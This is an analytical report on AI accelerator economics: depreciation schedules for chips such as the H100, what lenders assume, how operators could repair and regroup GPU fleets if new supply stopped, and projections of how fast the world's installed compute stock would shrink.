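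| Year | Cash after running costs | Straight-line charge | Profit | Sum-of-years-digits charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | $25,833 | $11,429 | $21,071 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | $11,133 | $9,524 | $8,276 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | $8,033 | $7,619 | $7,081 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,333 | $5,714 | $6,286 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,333 | $3,810 | $8,190 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,333 | $1,905 | $10,095 |

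Both methods charge $40,000 in total. Straight-line depreciation equals 21% of the cash the chip generates in year one and 56% in year six, so the chip looks very profitable when new and much less so later.

Zeoli overstates the fit of sum-of-years-digits depreciation when he writes that it stays within a few percentage points of the cash throughout. The chip earns 12% of its total cash in year six, but the method assigns only 5% of the cost to that year, a gap of seven points. In year two, the share of cost is six points higher than the share of cash. Sum-of-years-digits is much closer than straight-line depreciation in the first year, when straight-line is off by more than 15 points, but straight-line is closer in years two, three and six.

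The example also depends on an unusual moment. H100 buyers in 2023 saw rents fall, while buyers in October 2025 saw them rise. They would need different depreciation schedules for the same chip, and neither group could have known in advance which one to use. MBI Deep Dives similarly defends straight-line depreciation on the grounds that anything more elaborate might be guesswork. It adds that finance chiefs are unlikely to volunteer for a method that lowers profits while investors are watching AI spending so closely.

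US rules would allow the change. The National Law Review explains that companies may use any systematic and rational method, and that the straight line is only a convention. According to Zeoli, car-rental companies instead base depreciation on used-car prices and revise it every quarter, and Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 after the resale value of its electric cars fell.

Resale prices for chips give the critics only limited support. The National Law Review cites a report that H100s sell for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. But straight-line depreciation over six years also leaves half the cost on the books after three years, while a three-year life would leave nothing.

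### How growth flatters profits

If an owner bought the same number of chips every year, straight-line depreciation would understate the cost of the new chips and overstate the cost of the old ones by similar amounts, so the fleet's total profit would be about right.

Accelerator fleets are growing much too fast to be treated as constant in size. Zeoli calculates that when the installed base grows by 50% a year, 61% of the chips are no more than two years old, compared with 33% when it isn't growing. Under straight-line depreciation, young chips carry the same charge as old ones, though they bring in the most cash. In his model, straight-line depreciation equals 40% of the cash from a fleet of constant size, 31% at 50% growth and 29% at 75% growth. Sum-of-years-digits depreciation equals 40–41% in all three cases.

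At 50% growth, the owner therefore reports a profit equal to 69% of its cash, before other costs. If growth stopped, that would eventually fall to 60%, even if no chip failed or earned less than expected. An investor who took 69% as the normal margin would overvalue the company even if six years was the right life.

Nine points probably overstates the effect for today's fleets, because the model assumes that every new chip earns cash in the same pattern as the H100 bought in 2023. The effect is smaller when earnings are more even over a chip's life, and there is none if the chip earns the same amount every year.

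Depreciation will also rise as companies finish more data centres. The National Law Review reports that hyperscalers had more than $100 billion of assets under construction in late 2025, which they don't depreciate until the assets enter service. A chip that waits months for a building incurs no depreciation during that time, even though newer chips are already reducing what it will earn.

### What an outsider can find out

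Rajgopal meant his November 2026 reconstruction of Meta's fleet to test how much an outsider can learn, and he published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He says Meta's accounts are easier to interpret than a cloud company's because Meta doesn't rent computing power to others. In a shorter version for Forbes, he called for a fleet table that investors could audit.

He argues that the debate mixes up three separate questions, which can have different answers. They are whether a company spreads the cost over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep up with competitors, and whether the investment earns more than the money cost to raise. If the owner of Zeoli's H100 had scrapped it after three years, the chip would already have brought in $65,000 on a cost of $40,000, an excellent investment. But six-year depreciation would have overstated its profit by $20,000 over those three years.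 A chip that ran for six years but earned only $6,000 a year would have the right accounting life and still lose money.

Burry and Nvidia also measure value differently. Burry's argument from newer chips is about what Rajgopal calls replacement value (what the same computing capacity would cost today). Nvidia's argument that old chips are still busy is about value in use (what a chip still earns for its owner). Depreciation doesn't directly track either one. Replacement value can fall steeply while a chip remains profitable, particularly if the chip is used for something like Meta's advertising, where outsiders can't see what it earns.

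Parker, who runs the investment firm Buxton Helmsley, also declines to endorse Burry's $176 billion figure without a model that follows each year's purchases at each company. He wants companies to publish a separate accounting life for each type of equipment, the date of their last study and the effect of a change in those lives on future years. He also thinks they should explain their evidence, including resale prices and other companies' retirements, and test the assumption that old chips can move to lighter work. If companies also published their purchases and retirements by year, investors could do most of the calculation themselves.

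### What lenders assume

Zeoli reports that loans secured on GPUs are usually repaid over three to five years, which is shorter than the six-year accounting life and within the term of the customer's contract. The table compares the balance of a $40,000 loan, repaid evenly over four years, with the book value of the H100 in his example. For simplicity, the loan covers the whole price.

| End of year | Still owed | Book value, straight-line | Book value, sum-of-years-digits |
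|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $33,333 | $28,571 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $26,667 | $19,048 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $11,429 |
| 4 | 0 | $13,333 | $5,714 |

The loan balance stays close to the sum-of-years-digits value for the first three years. Zeoli concludes that lenders already treat chips as losing value in step with incoming cash. The repayment dates don't establish this, because a lender may want early repayment just to avoid depending on a second customer.

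CoreWeave's lenders seem similarly cautious. Cape Fear Advisors reports that they agreed to six-year straight-line depreciation of the GPUs, with no resale value at the end. They also limit how much CoreWeave can borrow based on its contracted revenue. They accepted the six-year life that Burry disputes, but they rely mainly on the customer's promise to pay.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be what chips earn after their first contract ends. Cape Fear Advisors argues that the second contract determines what the equipment is worth. A few reported renewals aren't enough evidence, because companies have a strong incentive to publicize successes and omit the rest. CoreWeave could publish the old and new price for every expiring contract, along with the share of chips that found no customer. If most four-year-old H100s found new customers at rents well above running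 cost, a three-year life would be clearly too short for that generation. Six years would look too long if many stood idle or earned barely enough to cover their electricity.

To settle the question, hyperscalers that use the chips they own would need to publish how many they retire, by year of purchase. Suppose a company bought 100,000 H100s in 2023 and still had 90,000 in use at the end of 2027. That would be strong evidence against Burry's view, especially if the company had enough new chips to replace them. If it had instead removed 60,000 to make room for newer ones, a six-year life for the rest would be hard to defend. Large write-downs or further cuts like Amazon's would also support Burry, although a lack of write-downs would prove little.

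Old chips that still work don't settle whether six years is too long. They may be the survivors of a much larger group, or in use only because new chips are scarce. Zeoli argues that even a chip that earns a good margin today may have lost most of its earning power early.

Annual chip launches don't settle whether six years is too long. Valens Research notes that hyperscalers keep older generations running while they install the newest systems, and that Burry assumes new chips make the old ones obsolete. How soon old chips become obsolete depends on how much more work new chips do per kilowatt and how many of them owners can get. If performance per kilowatt triples in four years, an old chip faces much the same competition at the end whether Nvidia makes the improvement in two launches or four.

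The A100's record is already evidence against applying a two-to-three-year life to every generation, but a shortage of new chips has contributed to that record. The fairest test would be how chips fare in their fourth to sixth years when supply is plentiful. For H100s installed in 2023, those years run from 2026 to 2029. Blackwell chips installed in 2026 won't complete their sixth year until 2032.

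## What could operators do to keep a fleet running without new chips?

If no new accelerators were on sale, operators would have little reason to retire one that still worked. The size of a fleet would then depend mainly on how many chips broke and how many of those the operators could repair.

### Why obsolescence would remove few chips

If no newer chip were available to make better use of the same electricity, an A100 would be worth running as long as its rental income exceeded its running cost. It would meet that condition more easily if rental prices rose as they did in 2026.

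If an operator replaces a sixth of its chips with better ones each year and loses another 1% to failures, stopping the upgrades would cut total removals from about 18% a year to 1%.

Some working chips would still leave service. The owner might not find a new customer after a contract ended, or the manufacturer might stop updating the software. But a manufacturer with nothing new to sell would have more reason to support its old chips.

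Operators already do part of this when chips are scarce, by keeping older chips in use. According to CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company was "largely sold out" of earlier Nvidia generations as well as current ones. Chips that come off contract can also run its inference service. That service's booked annual revenue grew from $1 million to more than $100 million within months.

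The call is weaker evidence on prices. The chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that older chips rent for as much as they did "years ago", or more, while the finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, compared prices only with those of about a year earlier. Agrawal's comparison fits better with H100 rents, which were far higher in 2023. He also said that only a very limited part of the fleet was up for renewal, so CoreWeave has not yet had to find a second customer for most of its chips.

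CoreWeave also kept expanding during its shortage, adding nearly 500 megawatts of active power in that quarter, a third of the 1.5 gigawatts it had at the end. AWS, which has retired A100s only when they failed, was still installing new chips too. Both companies could replace failed hardware, which they couldn't do for long if production ended.

### China's repair trade

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective GPUs that are under warranty, which normally lasts three years. US export rules bar it from repairing or replacing restricted chips inside China, so owners there rely on independent repair shops.

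BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen such firms. One had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it began working on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 a month and has a test room that can hold 256 servers. Another, which used to rent out GPUs, can repair up to 200 a month. Together, the two could handle about 8,400 chips a year, mostly H100s and A100s.

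The shops test software, repair fans, trace faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. The first firm charges 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,400–2,800) per GPU, and the second charges about 10% of the GPU's original price. At US rental rates, an A100 brings in about $7,000 a year after running costs, so even a $2,800 repair would pay for itself in about five months.

When chips are scarce, more repairs are worth paying for. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that the price of an A100 server in China rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. If the server has eight GPUs, each GPU's share of the price rose from about 25,000 yuan to as much as 75,000. A 20,000-yuan repair would have cost about 80% of that share before the increase and 27% at the higher price.

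The trade's figures for failure rates are much less useful. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. If that were the average for all GPUs, 20–50% would need repair each year, compared with the 0.5–3% that operators elsewhere probably replace. Repairs include small faults that wouldn't require replacement. But repair shops see only the chips that break, and nobody knows how many restricted GPUs are working in China, so the two firms' 8,400 repairs could come from 24,000 GPUs with a 35% annual repair rate or from 280,000 with a 3% rate.

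The firms also haven't published how many repairs succeed or how long repaired chips last. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". Customers evidently find the repairs worth paying for, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to discourage the trade.

China is an imperfect model of a complete stop in supply because new chips still reach it. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that prices nearly doubled as a crackdown on smuggling reduced supply, but customers could still buy the servers. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that Nvidia had resumed small legal shipments by September 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that both legal routes,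 renting abroad and buying cards that comply with the export rules, were running short in November. Chinese companies can also buy Huawei's accelerators.

In a worldwide stop, none of these sources would provide new chips. But repair might be easier than it is for Chinese shops, which get no help from Nvidia or its suppliers. Those companies could use their own engineers, test equipment and designs to repair old hardware.

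### Taking parts from dead nodes

A dead GPU can supply parts for others. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found Chinese repair shops salvaging silicon from the dead circuit boards of restricted GPUs and modifying it by hand. To move a soldered chip, a technician has to melt its connections, lift it off, prepare new solder and attach it to another board. Each step risks damaging the chip.

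Memory is the hardest part to salvage. Gaming cards have separate memory chips soldered to the board, as PC Gamer explains. But a shop can't normally move a single HBM stack from a dead accelerator to another, so it has to move the whole package, including the processor.

How much operators can salvage depends on a server's design. An H100 comes off its baseboard with four screws, so a technician can move it without soldering. According to SemiAnalysis, the GB200 puts the GPU, the CPU, the CPU's 512 GB of memory and the power-regulating parts on one circuit board. A small fault elsewhere on that board could put a working GPU out of use.

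Nvidia planned a more repairable board for the GB300, the successor to the GB200. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* reports that Nvidia returned to the older layout, which ruled out replacing individual GPUs, after two suppliers had installation problems. At the time, Nvidia still intended to use the new layout for its Rubin chips.

Operators can't change these designs after buying the racks. In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Vincent (2026) reports a similar argument from Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck, who says owners should plan a second use for AI hardware before installing it. Her company would profit from such planning, but her point applies equally to repair.

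### Regrouping the survivors

Many jobs need all eight chips in a node, so one dead chip can leave seven good ones without work. If each chip survives with probability s, independently of the others, all eight survive with probability s⁸. When 5% of chips have failed:

- nodes still whole: 0.95⁸ = 66%
- chips still working: 95%

Among 1,000 nodes, about 400 of the 8,000 chips are dead. They are spread over 337 nodes, which also contain about 2,290 working chips. Technicians could strip the 50 nodes with the most dead chips and use their working chips to replace the dead ones in the other 287. After about 290 moves, 950 nodes would have a full set of working chips.

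Stripping 50 nodes to repair the others restores nearly 95% of the original capacity, less whatever breaks during the moves. Even at four hours of labour per move, the work would take only about 1,200 hours. The stripped nodes would also provide spare fans, power supplies and baseboards.

Moving working chips between nodes helps less if jobs can use damaged nodes. A model that fits on one chip can run on each of the seven working chips in a node that has lost one, so no chip has to move. Clustered failures also reduce the benefit. If the 400 failed chips filled exactly 50 nodes, the other 950 nodes would already be fully working.

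Larger groups are much more likely to include a dead chip:

| Share of chips dead | Whole eight-chip nodes | Whole 72-chip racks | Chips still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 49% | 99% |
| 5% | 66% | 2.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.05% | 90% |

An operator can avoid most of this loss by running jobs that need only 64 of a rack's 72 chips. With 5% of chips dead, 99% of racks would still have at least 64 working chips. Those jobs would use about 88% of the original chips.

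If a job needs groups of 64 GPUs and the rack has no spares, one failed GPU disables its whole group. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) modelled such a cluster with about 32,000 GPUs. With 0.1% of them failed, only 94% of the cluster was available, because about 32 failed GPUs had disabled almost as many of the 500 groups. Keeping the job at full size would take about 2,500 spare GPUs. A fleet that lost 1% of its chips a year and replaced none would have 0.1% failed in about five weeks.

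One solution is software that keeps a damaged group of GPUs working. If two GPUs in a group of 64 fail, the software divides the model among the other 62 and gives them less data to process, so the rest of the cluster doesn't have to wait for them. In simulations, this limited the loss of training speed to 3% even when many GPUs had failed. The software also assigns damaged groups to the same copy of the model and lends healthy GPUs left idle to less urgent jobs.

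Giving the surviving GPUs extra power in the simulations reduced the loss to less than 1%. That is sensible when replacements are on the way, but the extra heat could shorten the lives of chips that operators cannot replace. The simulations also assumed that failed hardware returned within three to five days. Without replacements, the number of damaged groups would keep growing.

### Running chips slower and cooler

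The power a chip uses for switching its transistors is roughly proportional to

voltage² × clock speed

Lowering a chip's voltage and clock frequency by 10% each cuts its switching power by 27%, because that power scales with frequency times the square of voltage (0.9³ = 0.73). The chip loses at most 10% of its speed, and less on jobs that spend much of their time waiting for memory. Lower temperatures also slow most kinds of ageing, in some cases several-fold for a 20°C drop.

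But slowing a chip costs output immediately, while the benefit comes later. If derating (running a chip below its normal limits) cuts output by a share d and lowers the annual failure rate from λ₁ to λ₂, the slower fleet catches up after

t = −ln(1 − d) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)

For a 10% loss of speed that halves the failure rate:

- from 3% to 1.5% a year: 0.105 ÷ 0.015 = 7 years
- from 20% to 10% a year: 0.105 ÷ 0.10 = just over one year

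These are the times until the slower fleet does as much work per day as one run at full speed. It takes about twice as long to make up the output lost earlier. Derating is therefore worthwhile for chips that have started to fail as quickly as Titan's did, but not for a fleet that rarely fails.

Improving cooling usually makes sense first because it doesn't slow the chips. Lowering the voltage without lowering the clock can also save power, but it uses up the safety margin and can cause calculation errors. Keeping temperatures steady would reduce the strain on solder joints, so an operator might keep a chip on one long job instead of repeatedly stopping and starting it.

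### Finding work for unreliable chips

Some chips that fail too often for large training jobs could still run small ones. Suppose a chip faults once every 1,000 hours, about 50 times the Llama 3 rate. A hundred such chips in a 16,384-GPU job would cause a stop every ten hours and raise total interruptions by about 30%. If each chip instead ran its own small job and took ten minutes to restart after a fault, it would lose less than 0.02% of its time to restarts. Zimmer and colleagues describe a similar split on Titan, where Oak Ridge gave large jobs the newer GPUs first.

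Operators can also leave a fault unrepaired and work around it. *Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for Microsoft's ordinary cloud servers, which would keep running customers' programs with the faulty components switched off. Microsoft's *A fail-in-place approach for sustainable server operations* puts the reduction in repairs at 60% and mentions that replacement parts can be hard to find. The approach should suit GPU servers running small models, but the 60% comes from ordinary servers and may not apply to GPU servers.

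Chips that give wrong answers are much harder to reuse. A restart doesn't correct an error that nobody notices, and Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool detected only 70% of silent data corruption at ByteDance. Such chips are safe only for work that the operator can check easily, for example by repeating it on another chip.

### Holding spares

A few spares can keep a large job running if the operator can refill the pool. ByteDance calculated how many standby machines, each with 16 GPUs, would cover 99% of cases:

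| Machines in the job | Standby machines | Share held in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 256 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 512 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.4% |

Larger jobs need a smaller share of machines in reserve, so several operators could need fewer spares in total if they pooled them. But a network switch failure can remove 32 machines at once, far more than the reserve. ByteDance's system also refills its pool after each failure, and if new machines were unavailable, it could use only repaired ones.

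A 5% reserve, as in Delta's simulation, would last ten years if 0.5% of the fleet's chips failed permanently each year, or 20 months if 3% did. But keeping those spares idle wouldn't increase the total work the fleet could do. An operator would do better to use them for jobs it can interrupt, then move them to an important job when a chip running that job fails.

### When fans and cables run out too

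Many manufacturers could make the simpler parts of a server, even if accelerator production stopped. Accelerators themselves need advanced chip factories and specialised packaging.

| Part | Could another manufacturer supply it? |
|---|---|
| Fans and power supplies | Usually, though size, connectors and controls must match |
| Copper cables | Usually, though a rack's internal backplane is harder to copy |
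| Optical links | Often, if lasers and compatible electronics are available |
| Circuit boards and power regulators | Sometimes, with the design and the right components |
| Processor | No, not without the design and an advanced chip factory |
| HBM | No, few companies make it, and fitting it requires specialised packaging |

Replacing simple parts can be quick. Oracle's *Understanding Repair Categories*, a guide to one of its backup systems, lists fans, power supplies and disks that technicians can replace without shutting down the server. They can also replace external cables and network switches without shutting down the rack.

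Optical links could become scarce sooner than fans. In Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman on hardware ambitions, Trainium demand, AI and jobs*, Matt Garman lists laser capacity among the industry's supply limits, along with chips and power. If production of new AI servers stopped, though, fewer buyers would compete for the lasers.

If even simple parts were unavailable, operators could lose hosts much faster than chips failed. About 2% of IBM's hosts crashed each month. If every crash were permanent, about 78% of hosts (0.98¹²) would remain after a year. This is a pessimistic limit, since technicians could repair some hosts without new parts and others with components salvaged from dead hosts.

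If an operator regroups all the working parts into complete nodes, the scarcest part determines how many nodes can run. Suppose 95% of GPUs, 92% of baseboards and 85% of power supplies still work. If each node needs its full set of parts, the operator can assemble only 85% of the original nodes, leaving more than a tenth of the working GPUs idle.

Operators would then try to manage without the missing part, for example by powering several nodes from one larger supply. According to DatacenterDynamics, the French cloud company Scaleway extended the lives of ordinary servers to ten years by removing their RAID controllers, which manage groups of disks. No such workaround exists for a dead processor or HBM stack.

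## How fast would the installed stock shrink if new supply stopped?

If deliveries of new accelerators stopped, 86–98% of the world's AI computing capacity would probably still work five years later. This range assumes that operators permanently lose 0.5–3% of their chips a year, roughly their current replacement rate, and that the loss rate doesn't rise as chips wear. Some published assumptions would leave less than a third, largely because they count job interruptions or obsolescence as chip failures.

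### How large is the stock?

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be useful, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the total in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the data centre. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave about 16 million for the end of September 2025 and 20 million for the end of December. The January figure probably left out some sales from the fourth quarter of 2025.

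According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the whole stock grew at that rate, it went from 16 million H100-equivalents in September 2025 to about 42 million in September 2026. As an example of the pace, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, while Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025.

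Most of Epoch AI's estimates have 90% intervals that span a factor of about two, so 42 million is a rough figure. The calculations below give the share of the stock that survives, which doesn't depend on the stock's total size.

Epoch AI's totals also include chips that have since broken or left service. That matters little while sales are growing quickly. If sales grow by a factor g each year and chips fail at a constant rate λ, the share of all capacity ever sold that still works is

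ln g ÷ (ln g + λ)

With sales growing 2.5-fold a year (ln g = 0.92), 91% of the capacity ever sold would still be working even if chips failed at 9% a year.

### Chips sold but not yet running

Epoch AI counts chips that are ready for installation, and some of them aren't running yet. It estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in use if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

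The delay between Nvidia recording a sale and the chips entering use is uncertain. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to bring new hardware into use, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia can record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for example when it sells them to a server maker, so the full delay can be longer.

This backlog means that the working stock would grow at first if supply stopped. In the 2025 example, installing the waiting chips would raise it by 25% with a one-quarter delay and by 67% with a two-quarter delay. The time it would take for failures to cancel a 25% gain is

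ln(1.25) ÷ λ

which is more than seven years at a loss rate of 3% a year and 22 years at 1%. The gain depends on operators having enough finished buildings, power and network equipment for the waiting chips. A stop that also cut off switches or memory modules could leave some of them in warehouses.

The tables below treat all delivered capacity as the starting point, so they leave out this early rise.

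### How old is the stock?

Most of the world's accelerator capacity is very new. If the stock multiplies by g each year, then a years ago it was only g^−a of its present size, and everything added since is younger than a. Ignoring the few chips that have failed, the share of capacity younger than a is therefore

1 − g^−a

The stock's growth has slowed, so the estimated rate of shrinkage depends on which estimate of growth (g) is used. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its newer figures show the stock tripling in 2025. It also reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

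| Growth per year | Under one year old | Under two years | Under three years | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 60% | 84% | 94% | 1.1 years |
| 3.3 times | 70% | 91% | 97% | 0.8 years |

The newer growth rate, 2.5-fold a year, is the better guide to the present stock. At that rate, capacity doubles every nine months, so half of it is less than nine months old. The stock may be slightly younger than in the first row because it grew faster in 2025. If it grows 2.5-fold in 2026 after tripling in 2025, 87% of it will be less than two years old at the end of 2026.

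The stock is older when measured by number of chips than by computing power, because each new chip does more work. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that performance per chip grows about 1.6-fold a year. If the chips that companies buy improve at that pace, the number of chips also grows about 1.6-fold a year, and only 36% of them are less than a year old.

The stock looks younger by other measures of capacity. Peak arithmetic speed does not account for memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal when an AI agent works through a long task. Using an index that includes them, Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so about 78% of that capacity would be less than a year old.

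### A constant rate of loss

The simplest way to project the stock is to assume that the same share of the surviving chips fails each year, whatever their age. The share left after t years is then

S(t) = exp(−λt)

| Loss rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | What the rate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | GPUs replaced on Delta and, by inference, on Summit |
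| 4% a year | 96% | 89% | 82% | 67% | First failures on Titan, with its defective resistors |
| 9% a year | 91% | 76% | 64% | 41% | GPU and memory interruptions in Llama 3's training |
| 30% a year | 74% | 41% | 22% | 5% | The assumption in *GATE* |

Only the first row is based on evidence of how often healthy designs lose chips. A 4% loss is possible if a common part turns out to be defective. The 9% row would be right only if every GPU or memory fault that interrupted the Llama 3 run had destroyed a different GPU.

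If the stock shrank by 3% a year, the top of the likely range for replacements, 86% of it would be left after five years and 74% after ten. At 0.5% a year, 98% would be left after five years and 95% after ten.

Replacement rates may overstate permanent losses, because manufacturers can repair some returned chips. The rates often exclude failures during burn-in, so they may also understate losses soon after supply stops, when much of the stock would be new.

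If the failure rate is constant, the stock's young age does not affect how fast it shrinks, because a five-year-old chip is as likely to fail next month as a new one. A constant rate is a reasonable approximation only on the flat part of the bathtub curve.

### Retiring every chip at the same age

Suppose instead that no chip ever fails, but operators scrap every chip when it reaches age L. After t years without deliveries, the only chips left are those that were younger than L − t when supply stopped. Their share of the stock is

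S(t) = 1 − g^−(L−t)

until t reaches L, when the last chips go.

| Years after the stop | Scrapped at three, growth 2.5 | Scrapped at three, growth 3.3 | Scrapped at six, growth 2.5 | Scrapped at six, growth 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 | 84% | 91% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 94% | 97% |
| 4 | – | – | 84% | 91% |
| 5 | – | – | 60% | 70% |
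| 6 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The first row is below 100% because some chips would already be past the age limit.

With a six-year limit on service life, the stock hardly shrinks for the first three years after supply stops, then disappears over the next three. At the newer growth rate, 60% of the original capacity is lost in the sixth year, with more than half of that loss in the last six months. Faster growth before supply stops makes the early losses smaller and the final drop larger, because more of the capacity is almost the same age.

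If new supply stopped, 60% of the existing stock would be left after five years. Only 17% would be left if the fleet had stayed the same size for six years and had equal numbers of chips at every age. With a six-year life, that fleet would lose a sixth of its original stock each year.

### Adding wear

Real chips would neither fail at a constant rate forever nor all stop at the same age. A more realistic calculation combines random failures with wear that becomes more likely as a chip gets older. The Weibull distribution provides the second part. Suppose the cumulative hazard at age a is

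H(a) = 0.01a + 0.01 × (a/3)^γ

The first term represents random failures of 1% a year. The second represents wear, which has removed about 1% of chips by age three, and the shape γ determines how steeply it rises after that. A chip that is now a years old survives another t years with probability

exp(−[H(a + t) − H(a)])

Take a shape of 3, which makes the hazard from wear four times as high when a chip's age doubles. The newest group of chips is about half a year old. Over the next eight years, its cumulative hazard rises by

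0.01 × 8 + 0.01 × (8.5³ − 0.5³) ÷ 3³ = 0.08 + 0.227 = 0.307

so exp(−0.307), or 74%, of the group survives. The table repeats this for older groups, with capacity growing 2.5-fold a year before the stop.

| Age when supply stops | Share of capacity | Age eight years later | Share of group surviving | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 years | 60% | 8.5 years | 74% | 44% |
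| About 1.5 years | 24% | 9.5 years | 67% | 16% |
| About 2.5 years | 10% | 10.5 years | 60% | 6% |
| 3.5 years or so | 6% | 11.5 years | 53% | 3% |

About 69% of the capacity is left after eight years, compared with 92% if random failures were the only cause of loss.

The result depends heavily on the shape. The first case in the next table has no wear. In all the others, wear has removed 1% of chips by age three.

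| Shape of wear | Rise in wear hazard when age doubles | Left after 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wear | – | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| 2 | 2 times | 95% | 91% | 84% |
| 3 | 4 times | 94% | 87% | 69% |
| 4 | 8 times | 93% | 79% | 40% |
| 5 | 16 times | 90% | 65% | 10% |

The results differ by only seven percentage points after three years, but after eight the stock could be almost intact or almost gone. An operator couldn't tell these cases apart using records from chips' first three years, because in every row with wear, about 400 of 10,000 chips would have been lost by age three. With a shape of 5, halving the wear by age three from 1% to 0.5% would raise the capacity left after eight years from 10% to 27%.

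Titan is the only accelerator fleet with a published estimate of the shape parameter, which was about 5 for disconnections and higher for many memory errors. But those failures came from a defective resistor. The world's stock contains many designs, running at different temperatures and on different workloads in thousands of buildings. These accelerators are unlikely to wear out at the same time, so the stock would probably shrink more gradually than a single steep curve suggests.

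A defect in one popular design is a more plausible way to lose a large share of the stock quickly. Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the world's capacity, and in January 2026 one model, the B300, made up most of the capacity it was selling. Suppose one design provides a third of the stock and fails at 1% a year for three years, then at 20% a year, close to Titan's peak failure rate. If the rest of the stock keeps failing at 1% a year, 85% of the capacity remains after five years and 73% after eight. Oak Ridge kept Titan running by finding or manufacturing thousands of replacement cards, which nobody could do if the supply of new chips had stopped.

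### The 30% a year in GATE

*GATE*, which Epoch AI built to study the economic effects of AI automation, assumes that the stock of computing hardware loses 30% a year. In its notation, the stock Q changes according to

dQ/dt = I × H − δQ

where I is investment in new hardware, H is the amount of computing each dollar buys, and δ is the loss rate of 0.3. If supply stops, the first term becomes zero and the stock shrinks as exp(−0.3t), which leaves 22% after five years.

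The 30% comes from the study of Titan, whose failure rate averaged about 4% a year. *GATE* describes the 30% as a mixture of physical breakdown and obsolescence, but the Titan study measured only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how fast chips become obsolete.

Including obsolescence also makes the figure unsuitable for a supply stop. Q measures how many operations the stock can perform in a year, and a chip can perform as many after a better one comes out as before. Its capacity disappears only if its owner switches it off, usually to make room for something better. *GATE* already accounts for better hardware through H, which raises how much computing new investment buys.

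Even while the stock is growing, the assumed loss rate noticeably affects how much new capacity goes to replacing losses. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, replacement would take about a quarter of all new capacity at a loss rate of 30% a year, and about 1% at a loss rate of 1% a year.

### Epoch AI's five-year lifespan

In a 2025 estimate of Nvidia's installed computing power, Epoch AI instead assumed that GPU lifespans follow a bell curve with an average of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. About two-thirds of GPUs would then fail between the ages of 3.5 and 6.5 years.

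Epoch AI chose five years as a midpoint between two estimates of the mean time between failures, 2.9 years for Titan and about nine for Llama 3. The second figure comes from 268 GPU-related interruptions:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days ÷ 268 = 3,301 days, or 9.0 years

Epoch AI points out that these failures didn't necessarily destroy the GPU, so both figures are lower bounds on its lifespan. If both applied to the same kind of chip, its average lifespan would be at least nine years, so the midpoint of the two figures isn't a reasonable average.

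The Titan figure is also far too short for the machine as a whole, which had about one first failure per 24 GPU-years of operation.

The bell curve also assumes that most chips fail within a few years of one another. The data don't support this, because a mean time between failures doesn't indicate when chips wear out.

Epoch AI repeated its calculation with average lifespans of three and nine years, and its estimate of the stock at the end of 2024 hardly changed. If new supply stopped, however, the assumed lifespan would almost entirely determine how fast the stock shrank. The last two columns below apply each lifespan to a stock that had been growing 2.5-fold a year.

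| Assumed average lifespan | Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's stock | Left three years after a stop | Left five years after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | About 3 million H100-equivalents | 33% | 4% |
| 5 years | About 4 million | 73% | 29% |
| 9 years | About 4 million | 99% | 94% |

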